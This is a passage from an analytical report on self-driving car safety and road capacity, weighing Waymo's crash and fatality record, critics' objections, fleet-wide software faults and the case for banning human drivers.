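- In 12, someone hit a moving Waymo.
- In 2, nobody touched the Waymo at all.
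- In 4, the blame was mixed or unclear.

Most of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved too much caution, such as stopping on a freeway just past an entrance ramp. The exception was a car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph. The car was under the speed limit but perhaps should have been going more slowly at drop-off time. An earlier review of 45 crashes, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, found that Waymo was most clearly to blame for a crash in which a wheel came off.

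A serious weakness of these reviews is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to read such descriptions and compared its answers with the coded record of which parts of the vehicles had touched. The coded record showed that the self-driving car had run into something or someone in 26 crashes. The model identified only 7 of them from the text, even though Jang had told it to ignore the company's framing and go by the points of contact. The same descriptions may mislead human readers in the same way.

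Jang therefore used the coded record to estimate how often self-driving cars run into the vehicle in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one striking car and one struck car. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the companies' descriptions.

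A driverless car that brakes abruptly could cause other drivers to hit it from behind, but if this were a big problem, people should rear-end Waymos more often than they rear-end each other. Teoh and colleagues found that drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended other human drivers, although with only 13 crashes, the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's larger count of rear-end injury crashes also shows a reduction, of 48%. Needless braking may still have caused some individual crashes.

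### What the record can show about deaths

At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce about three deaths. Numbers this small depend heavily on luck, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance and an 8% chance of six or more.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a think tank, concluded that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The lower end of that range follows from a short calculation. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below the human one, its developer must drive far enough that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

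e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *N* = 3.0 ÷ *r*

At a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, *N* is about 272 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, but people have died in crashes involving them. With two deaths, the same test requires about 570 million miles.

The distance needed also depends on how much safer the car is. A car that reduced deaths by 80% would have about an 87% chance of passing the test at 570 million miles. Proving a 20% improvement would take about 4.9 billion miles, or almost 25 years at Waymo's present pace of 200 million miles a year. Over that distance, about 54 deaths would be expected with human drivers and 43 with the self-driving car. Over a shorter distance, the expected difference would be small enough for chance alone to explain.

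*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by January 2026. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The report filed with NHTSA gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. An empty Waymo was slowing to turn into a car park and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit its rear corner and fell. Another car then ran over the rider, and its driver fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The Waymo does not appear to have been mainly responsible for either crash.

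The count may have risen since then. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary from September, mentions a fatal collision but doesn't identify it. Waymo's total of three crashes with a serious injury or death through June should include both known fatal crashes, so there could have been at most one other fatal crash by then, unless a police report was missing.

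Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a worse record than the average American driver's. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for human drivers.

But this compares two different units. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in the four cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about three fatal crashes over 127 million miles and about six over 271.3 million.

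If Waymo's total in June was still two, average human drivers would have about a 6% chance of doing as well or better over the same distance. If the total was three, the chance would be about 15%. This is some evidence that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it falls short of the usual standard of proof. The comparison is also imperfect because the human figure includes trucks and faster suburban roads.

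Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own product.

Waymo does not claim to have shown a lower death rate. Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that the company has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who estimated the death rate for unimpaired drivers, thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo would need almost nine more years to reach that total at its current pace, but far less time if its fleet grows as planned.

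### The critics' case

Zipper's article brought together several researchers who doubt that anyone has shown robotaxis to be safer than human drivers. He is right that no one has shown this for deaths. His case about crashes in general looks weaker than it did in January, because the IIHS study came out six months later.

Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, has said that he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis, and that Waymo controls what it releases. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Teoh and colleagues have since used the federal reports to produce the kind of outside analysis Liu wanted, but they still had to trust the company's mileage. If Waymo had overstated its miles, both sets of results would make its cars look safer than they are. Nothing suggests that it has, but a legal duty to report mileage would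 remove the doubt.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that Waymo's safety figures are incomplete without information on the remote staff who help its cars. Waymo points to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, which found that its remote assistance follows industry standards. The crash rate also measures the whole service, including the remote staff, so their help does not make the figures wrong. But the figures describe a service with a certain level of staffing, and Cummings has a point that nobody outside the company knows how much less safe it would be with fewer remote staff.

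Liu also thinks it is unfair to compare cars that mostly use streets with limits of 35 mph or less with people who drive everywhere. Both Waymo and IIHS partly address this objection by excluding freeways from the human figures. But IIHS did not match speed limits on the remaining roads. In its study, about 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slower roads could explain some of Waymo's advantage on injuries.

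Koopman objects that Waymo's cars drive around half their miles in California with nobody inside to be hurt. Even if robotaxis drove only as well as ordinary taxis, he would expect them to cause a third as much harm to their occupants. Empty cars do bias the comparison. Jang found that 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% for human-driven vehicles. When the driverless car had someone inside, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury.

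Empty seats can't explain most of Waymo's results. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rates of airbag crashes and injury crashes are both 82% below the benchmark. An empty car hurts a pedestrian as badly as a full one, yet Waymo's rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is 93% below the benchmark. Even tripling Waymo's injury crashes to allow for empty seats would leave its rate 46% below the benchmark, and tripling is far too harsh because many of the injured are outside the car.

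Software updates are a harder problem. Liu and Koopman point out that a record built up over years combines many versions of the software, and the latest version could be worse. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Victor replies that every major update goes through simulation, road tests and a readiness review. The record has been fairly steady so far. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of 2025 and still 82% six months and 100 million miles later. But restarting the count after each update would make it nearly impossible to establish a death rate for any version, because no version would last for hundreds of millions of miles. Regulators will probably have to rely on both past results and tests of each new release.

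Like the national death rate, the human benchmark includes impaired drivers, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a local rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. For serious injuries, though, the margin is so wide that the choice of benchmark may not matter much. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, the benchmark would be 29 crashes, and Waymo's three would still be about 90% lower.

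### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Other companies have released too little data for anyone to calculate a comparable crash rate. Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. That could mean the cars are very safe or that they drove very little. Tesla blacks out the descriptions in its crash reports, so outsiders can't tell what happened.

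Amazon's Zoox reported five injury crashes in the same period. May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small American cities, reported two. In one, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the wheel, which stopped the shuttle from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Some of these cars had staff on board, so these figures are not a record of driverless cars, regardless of mileage.

Baidu's Apollo Go, the large Chinese service, announced in February that it had covered more than 118 million driverless miles. That would be enough for a useful second test of the technology if good crash data were available, but the Chinese government publishes none. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about self-driving car crashes. The few crashes known outside China, including several after Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan in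 April, don't show how often the service's cars crash.

These companies may not perform as well as Waymo. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared Waymo with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that once competed with it in San Francisco. They found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile when each company had driven roughly a million driverless miles or less in the city. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company took its driverless cars off the road. General Motors closed Cruise the following year.

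Cruise and Waymo held the same kind of permit, drove in the same city and would both count as Level 4. But each company writes its own software, chooses its own sensors and decides when its cars are ready to drive without a person. Those decisions affect safety, and no one can tell from the label "self-driving" how well a company has made them.

Research that seems to cover the whole industry may describe only one firm. Jang notes that Waymo's federal reports list "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise's listed a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 gets 456, of which 455 are Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. Without that data, a law that replaced human drivers with self-driving cars in general would be based on a single company's record.

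## How many deaths an all-self-driving fleet could prevent

Waymo's safety record comes mostly from city streets in places with little snow. A ban on human driving would put self-driving cars, many from other makers, on every kind of road in all weather. The number of deaths prevented would depend on how much of Waymo's safety advantage held for those cars and conditions.

### The IIHS estimate of 2020

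IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reported that automation might prevent only about a third of crashes if the cars drove too much like people. At the time, there was still very little driverless travel to measure.

The researchers reviewed more than 5,000 crashes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which is also the source of the 94% figure for human error. They sorted the drivers' errors into five categories:

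- Sensing and perceiving, such as being distracted or noticing a hazard too late.
- Predicting, such as misjudging a gap in traffic or what another person was about to do.
- Planning and deciding, such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely.
- Execution, such as swerving the wrong way or overcorrecting.
- Incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep.

They then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and software that never malfunctioned. They assumed these vehicles would prevent all crashes involving an incapacitated driver (10%) and all those caused only by errors of perception (23%). IIHS's *Status Report* (2020) attributes another 61% to bad decisions, misjudgments and similar errors, and 2% to vehicle failure. The causes of the other 4% are unknown. The researchers thought most of these crashes might still happen unless developers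 designed the cars to put safety before speed and convenience.

They illustrated the point with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to Brookings, the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and could not predict her path. The car's automatic braking was switched off, and the safety driver, who was allegedly watching a television show on her phone, braked too late. The sensors had detected Herzberg, so better sensors alone might not have saved her.

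Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that the study took too narrow a view of which crashes automation could prevent, according to Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds*. Waymo's later record supports the objection. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction that would be very hard to achieve by preventing only the crashes caused by perception errors or incapacity. They must also be avoiding many of the crashes that IIHS attributed to bad judgment. Their largest advantage is at junctions, where drivers must judge gaps and guess what others will do.

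But the 2020 estimate applied only to cars that made the same choices about risk as people do. Waymo's cars are more cautious, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

The figure was also for crashes, not deaths. Drunk drivers are involved in 30% of American road deaths, but all forms of incapacitation accounted for only 10% of the crashes in the study, partly because the survey left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. Even a car with human-like judgment would therefore probably prevent more than a third of deaths.

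Developers still have to choose between speed and safety. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and the child reportedly had minor injuries. Waymo has said that, in its simulation, a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed.

That may be true, but a slightly slower car might not have hit the child. Hard braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, so the braking that slowed this car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped one travelling at about 15.9 mph (√(17² − 6²)). Driving that much more slowly past a school would add only a few seconds to a trip.

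### From city streets to every road

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Its cars have had repeated trouble with freeway construction zones. In April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into Phoenix freeway work zones six times across two separate days, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area because the software failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software in 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

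The update did not solve the problem. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass police slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, to "evaluate our performance".

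The cars on Highway 101 did not hit anyone, and the incidents don't show whether Waymo's cars enter work zones more often than human drivers do. But Waymo has twice returned to freeways after a fix and then had to leave again. Its freeway record is also far too short to support an estimate of deaths. Freeways are among the safest roads for human drivers because they have no junctions or oncoming traffic, so self-driving cars have less room to improve on human drivers there.

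Rural roads account for 41% of American road deaths, and Waymo has almost no record on them. There is good reason to think self-driving cars would help, because most rural deaths involve a vehicle leaving its lane or the road, which should happen less often without drunk, drowsy or speeding drivers. But rural roads may have faded markings, loose gravel and animals, and a car that needs remote help may have no phone signal.

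The cut in deaths across all roads is an average of the cuts on each kind of road, weighted by the share of deaths that happen there. If self-driving cars reduced urban deaths by 90% but rural deaths by only 50%, the overall cut would be 74%:

0.59 × 90% + 0.41 × 50% = 74%

Evidence on how self-driving cars handle snow is only now emerging. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claimed that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but the company was still developing their ability to drive in snowier weather. It began opening driverless rides to the public in Denver in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Driverless testing followed in downtown Detroit in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). The crash data through June therefore probably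 include very little driving on snow, and this winter will be the first real test of it with paying passengers.

Heavy rain has already caused problems for self-driving cars. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 cars. It had no permanent fix ready, so it restricted where and when the cars could drive if flooding was likely. Several of its cars still encountered floodwater in Atlanta in May, and the company paused service there, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

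Waymo has a good record partly because it keeps its cars off the road in difficult conditions. That is sensible for a taxi company, since passengers can find another way home. If human driving were illegal, a car that would not run in a blizzard would leave its owner stranded, and a fleet that could not use freeways would leave them nearly empty. Developers would be under pressure to let cars drive in conditions that Waymo can now avoid.

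### From Waymo's fleet to everyone's cars

Waymo owns all of its driverless cars, so it can inspect them, update them and take them out of service at any time. In June it installed the construction-zone update in its entire driverless fleet within two weeks. Private owners might put off updates, drive on worn tyres or leave a cracked sensor unrepaired for months. Mechanical failures happen even in Waymo's fleet, where a wheel has come off a car. Carmakers could reduce the risk by designing cars that won't drive when they detect a serious fault, but not every fault is detectable.

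Cars also last much longer than most software companies support their products. Smith argues that vehicles that stay on public roads for decades "need oversight for decades". General Motors closed Cruise a few years after its first driverless rides. If Cruise had sold its cars to families, someone would have had to keep updating them or take them off the road.

The self-driving features in cars that people can buy still need human supervision, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. Tesla is pressing regulators to let it sell the Cybercab to the public. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm tests new car technology, praised the progress of Tesla's supervised system but told drivers to expect an error eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. A system that needs a human to step in that often is far from able to drive itself, even if not every error would cause a crash.

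When a car can switch between human and computer driving, the driver can also be mistaken about which is in control. The American football coach Kyle Shanahan bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing that his Tesla was steering, and it crashed into oncoming traffic. A ban on human driving would remove that confusion if the car really could drive itself.

Cost may also affect safety. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras alone to make its cars cheaper, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that Tesla's approach is safe enough, though it may turn out to be. The *Nature Communications* study that Skeptic describes is not much help either. It compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated features with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, and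 found lower risks for the automated group in most situations but higher ones at dawn and dusk and during turns. It mixed self-driving cars with cars that only assist a driver, so its results may not apply to either.

Weaker self-driving systems would greatly reduce the number of deaths prevented. If half of all miles were driven by cars that cut the death rate by 90%, and half by cheaper cars that cut it by 40%, the average cut would be 65%, and the cheaper cars would account for six-sevenths of the remaining deaths. Buyers might also prefer cars that drive a little faster, which would give makers a commercial reason to relax the caution that IIHS thought essential.

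### A worked estimate

A simple formula combines the change in safety with the change in travel:

deaths = 36,640 × (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*)

If an all-self-driving fleet cut the death rate per mile by 80% and travel grew by 30%, American road deaths would fall from NHTSA's 2025 estimate to about 9,500 a year.

| Cut in the death rate | No extra travel | 30% more travel | 60% more travel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
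| One-third | 24,400 | 31,800 | 39,100 |
| 50% | 18,300 | 23,800 | 29,300 |
| 80% | 7,300 | 9,500 | 11,700 |
| 95% | 1,800 | 2,400 | 2,900 |

With a cut of only a third, 50% more travel would cancel the whole benefit.

All of these numbers are too optimistic in one respect because the formula applies the cut to every road death, including many motorcycle and truck deaths that replacing cars would not prevent. Motorcyclist deaths and deaths in crashes involving large trucks made up about 29% of the total in 2024, with a little double counting where a truck hit a motorcyclist.

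Self-driving cars would still prevent some of these deaths. If *u* is the share of all road deaths that they cannot affect, and those deaths stay constant, the formula becomes:

deaths = 36,640 × [(1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*) + *u*]

Suppose that self-driving cars could not prevent half of the motorcycle and truck deaths, so that *u* is about 15%. With an 80% cut and 30% more travel, the total is about 13,600 deaths instead of 9,500. If they could prevent none of those deaths, the total is about 17,400. With *u* at 15%, even perfect cars would leave about 5,500 deaths a year. At that point, automating trucks or making motorcycling safer would prevent more deaths than improving the cars further.

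The right value of *r* is uncertain. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is encouraging, but it does not measure deaths, and the gaps in the evidence on rural roads, snow and other makers' cars are reasons to assume a lower number. A range of 50% to 80% seems reasonable for a national fleet. With 30% more travel and *u* at 15%, that range gives about 25,700 to 13,600 deaths a year, or 11,000 to 23,000 lives saved. The lower death toll is close to the 15,000 that the United States would have with human drivers at Britain's current death rate per mile.

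The number of lives saved also depends on how many people would have died without self-driving cars. Human-driven cars are getting safer too, and replacing the fleet will take many years. If road deaths had fallen by a quarter by then, to about 27,500, cutting them to 13,600 would save about 14,000 lives a year instead of 23,000.

### What removing the last human drivers would add

The benefit may be larger than an estimate based on Waymo's current record, because human drivers cause many of Waymo's crashes. In 72 of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, someone else hit the Waymo. If the same proportion applies to the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's data, about 169 happened that way. If self-driving cars replaced the other drivers and made 80% fewer such mistakes, the 169 would fall to about 34. Waymo would then have about 48 injury crashes instead of 183, which would put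 it 95% below the human benchmark instead of 82%.

That figure is probably too high. A Waymo that was hit may still have been partly at fault, and some of the people who hit Waymos were riding motorcycles or driving trucks, which a ban on human-driven cars might not cover. In the fatal crash in Tempe, such a ban would have removed the driver who ran over the motorcyclist, but it would not have stopped the motorcyclist from first hitting the Waymo.

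Most of the benefit would also arrive before the last human driver had gone. For two cars to collide, one driver usually has to make a dangerous mistake and the other has to fail to avoid it. If *h* is the share of driving that people do, a rough model of these crashes is:

crashes = [*h* + *e*(1 − *h*)] × [*h* + *a*(1 − *h*)]

Here *e* is how often a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake, and *a* is how often it fails to avoid someone else's mistake, both relative to a human driver. Suppose *e* is 0.2, *a* is 0.5, and 100 people a year die in two-car crashes when humans do all the driving. Automating the first tenth of driving reduces deaths from 100 to 87, while automating the last tenth reduces them from 15 to 10.

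Switching the first tenth of the fleet to self-driving cars saves 13 lives, while switching the last tenth saves 5, because a careless driver is less dangerous when the cars nearby are good at getting out of the way. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever self-driving cars are better than people at both driving carefully and avoiding other drivers' mistakes. This weakens the safety case for banning human driving late in the transition, unless the people still driving are much more dangerous than average. For crashes that involve only one car, each tenth saves the same number of lives.

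Communication between cars could prevent further crashes. A car that brakes hard could warn those behind it before they see its brake lights, and two cars approaching a blind corner could exchange positions. Waymo's cars already have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, even though most of the traffic they meet sends them no messages, so communication has little left to prevent there. It could do more about rear-end crashes, where Waymo's reduction is only 48%.

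Cars would still have to detect pedestrians and cyclists, who may not carry a transmitter, and handle false messages or a failed network. Much of the safety benefit would not require a ban on human driving, because human-driven cars could carry transmitters too.

### Faults that affect every car at once

Human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another. When a driver in Ohio falls asleep, drivers in Texas are no more likely to do so. Cars with the same software can all have the same fault, so a self-driving fleet with a much lower average death rate than human drivers could still have some weeks with very many deaths.

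Waymo's school-bus recall shows how this can happen. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and Waymo's cars did stop. They were also designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. Some cars then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out, because their software calculated that they were in its way. All 3,067 recalled cars had the fault, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

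Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, according to The Robot Report. The incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

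Skeptic points out that one update can correct thousands of cars at once, whereas a person who illegally passes a school bus may never learn from it. But the construction-zone and school-bus cases show that the first fix may not be enough, and an update introduced the school-bus fault.

A faulty update is more dangerous in a larger fleet. Suppose an update causes one extra death per 100 million miles. Waymo drives about 30 million miles in eight weeks, so it would most likely have no extra deaths and might not notice the fault. Americans drive about 9 billion miles a day. If every car had the update, there would be about 90 extra deaths a day, or roughly 5,000 in eight weeks.

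Investigators would presumably notice 90 extra deaths a day long before then. A gradual release would also limit the harm. If 1% of the national fleet received the update first, those cars would drive about 630 million miles in a week and have about six extra deaths, on top of the one or two expected if the cars were otherwise 80% safer than today's drivers. That increase would reveal the fault before the other cars received the update.

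Gradual release works less well for faults that appear only in rare conditions, because a trial in normal weeks would not expose them. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars could handle individual broken traffic signals, but the company had not planned for so many to fail together. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee had warned about this problem a year earlier. The power cut affected only part of one city, and he expects a regional power or phone failure, a large earthquake or a mass evacuation to be far worse, especially once people depend on self-driving cars.

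Cyberattacks are also hard to test for, because attackers look for conditions that the developers did not consider. Someone who gained control of a company's update system might be able to stop or misdirect all of its cars. Attackers might also be able to fool the cars without entering the system. Researchers have altered stop signs so that computer vision software read them as 45 mph speed limit signs, according to Brookings, and a similar trick could work on every car with the same software. Human-driven cars with internet connections have some of the same vulnerabilities, but their drivers can still recognize the stop sign and brake.

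With several independent makers, a fault or attack would affect only some of the cars, but safety would vary more from car to car. Requiring every maker to use the safest company's software would lower the average death rate, but a single fault could then affect cars across the whole country.

A national fleet would also be harder to discipline. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company gave regulators a video that showed a human driver hitting the pedestrian first, but it did not mention the dragging, according to Smith. Cruise later paid a criminal fine. Few people depended on its cars when California withdrew its permit, so the shutdown caused little disruption. California could bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 for the same reason. If one company's software drove a third of the cars in a country that banned human driving, regulators who found a dangerous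 fault would have to choose between leaving the software on the road and stranding millions of people.

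## How self-driving cars change the capacity of roads

People hope self-driving cars will ease congestion largely because the cars could follow each other more closely than human drivers do. Today's self-driving cars do not reliably do that, and most of the large published gains in road capacity come from theory or simulation.

### Headway and capacity

Headway is the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point in a lane. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

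capacity in vehicles per hour = 3,600 ÷ average headway in seconds

An average headway of 1.8 seconds gives 2,000 vehicles an hour, which is roughly what a busy motorway lane carries now. Halving the headway to 0.9 seconds would double the capacity to 4,000.

Headway includes the time a car takes to cover its own length. At 67 mph (30 metres per second), a car travels 27 metres in 0.9 seconds. If cars are 5 metres long, the gap between them is 22 metres. At 22 mph, the same headway would leave a gap of only 4 metres, so a capacity of 4,000 cars an hour per lane is much harder to reach on a city street than on a motorway.

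How closely a car can safely follow another depends on how quickly it reacts and how hard each car can brake. Suppose two cars are travelling at 67 mph. The front car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, but the rear car by only 6, perhaps because its tyres are worn. The front car needs 56 metres to stop and the rear car needs 75, so the gap must be at least 19 metres, plus the distance the rear car travels before its brakes act.

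If the second car relies on its own sensors, it might take half a second to detect the braking and respond. It would travel 15 metres in that time and need a headway of about 1.3 seconds. If the front car instead sent a radio message as soon as it braked, the delay might fall to a tenth of a second and the headway to about 0.9 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the largest estimates of capacity assume that cars communicate.

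Radio can also warn a car about vehicles its sensors cannot detect. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) models a system in which each car receives the position, speed and acceleration of several cars ahead. A human-driven car in the middle of the line breaks this chain of messages, and the car behind it often has to leave a longer gap.

### How closely self-driving cars follow now

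The best recent evidence comes from *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026). They divided recordings of real vehicles, including data published by Waymo, into more than ten million four-second segments of one vehicle following another. Automated cars kept longer headways than human drivers at 22 mph, but shorter ones at 45 and 67 mph.

That pattern is unhelpful for congestion, because queued traffic moves slowly. Lyu and colleagues simulated the measured behaviour on a single-lane loop, and a fully automated fleet reached a higher peak flow than human drivers at the two higher speeds. Once the road became congested, the fully automated fleet had a lower flow than any of the mixed or human-driven fleets shown. At 22 mph, some mixed fleets did even worse than a fully automated one, because automated cars left especially long gaps behind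 human drivers.

The high-speed result needs some caution because the data includes cars using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while a person drives. Lyu and colleagues also warn that the shorter headways at higher speeds may partly reflect the motorways where much of that data was collected. None of the cars in their simulations communicated with each other.

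Self-driving software can be far more cautious than this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 120 runs behind another vehicle. It never hit the vehicle, but its median headway while cruising was 8.5 seconds. At that headway, a lane would carry only about 420 vehicles an hour. None of the large robotaxi fleets use Autoware, so the result is weak evidence about Waymo's cars.

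Developers could program shorter gaps between cars, but they would give up some of the caution that probably helps explain Waymo's good crash record. Communication between cars eases this trade-off by giving each car more warning at the same gap.

Human drivers also change their behaviour around self-driving cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes several earlier studies in which people followed self-driving cars more closely than they followed each other. In one field experiment, they also accepted smaller gaps, apparently because they expected the self-driving car to give way. Closer following adds a little capacity but makes driving somewhat less safe. If people keep cutting in front of cautious self-driving cars, those cars will keep slowing down to restore their gaps. This problem would disappear if every car drove itself.

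### What a few human drivers do to capacity

Suppose that cars can eventually follow each other at 0.9 seconds, but only when a self-driving car is behind another self-driving car. In every other case the headway stays at 1.8 seconds. If *p* is the self-driving share and the cars are in random order, the chance that both cars in a pair are self-driving is *p*². The average headway is therefore:

average headway = *p*² × 0.9 + (1 − *p*²) × 1.8

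| Self-driving share | Average headway (seconds) | Vehicles per hour per lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.80 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1.79 | 2,010 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 2,290 |
| 75% | 1.29 | 2,780 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 3,360 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 3,640 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 4,000 |

Switching the first half of the cars to self-driving adds only about 290 vehicles an hour to the road's capacity, while switching the last tenth adds about 640, raising it from 3,360 to 4,000. The Bureau of Public Roads formula implies that this last increase would halve the delay if traffic did not grow. The gain from the last tenth is the strongest capacity argument for excluding human drivers. The pattern was the reverse for deaths in two-car crashes, where switching the last tenth saved the fewest lives.

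Simulations give similar numbers. *Influence of CAV Clustering Strategies on Mixed Traffic Flow Characteristics* (2020) cites one that reached 4,250 vehicles an hour per lane when every car could communicate, and another that reached 3,600 when 90% could. Nobody has measured flows like these on a public motorway.

Following the method in *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the calculation assumes that cars travel in random order and that each kind of pair has its own average headway. Capacity would rise sooner if self-driving cars grouped together, because more of them would follow another self-driving car. It would also rise sooner if they could follow human drivers as closely as they follow each other. In that case, the last tenth of cars to become self-driving would add about 360 vehicles an hour instead of 640.

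The formula also leaves out trucks, bad weather and cars changing lanes to join or leave the road. It assumes that cars from every maker can exchange messages and rely on them. The roads further along must also have room for the cars. If a motorway lane sends 4,000 cars an hour towards a junction that can handle only 900 an hour, the queue there will just get longer.

Even if all the assumptions hold, they do not quite justify a ban on human driving. The simulated cars that reached 4,250 vehicles an hour used cooperative adaptive cruise control. This system uses radio messages from other cars to help control a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and a person can still steer. A government could therefore require every car on a busy motorway to have this equipment switched on. That should give much of the same capacity while leaving a person in charge of the car, though it would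 exclude old cars without radios.

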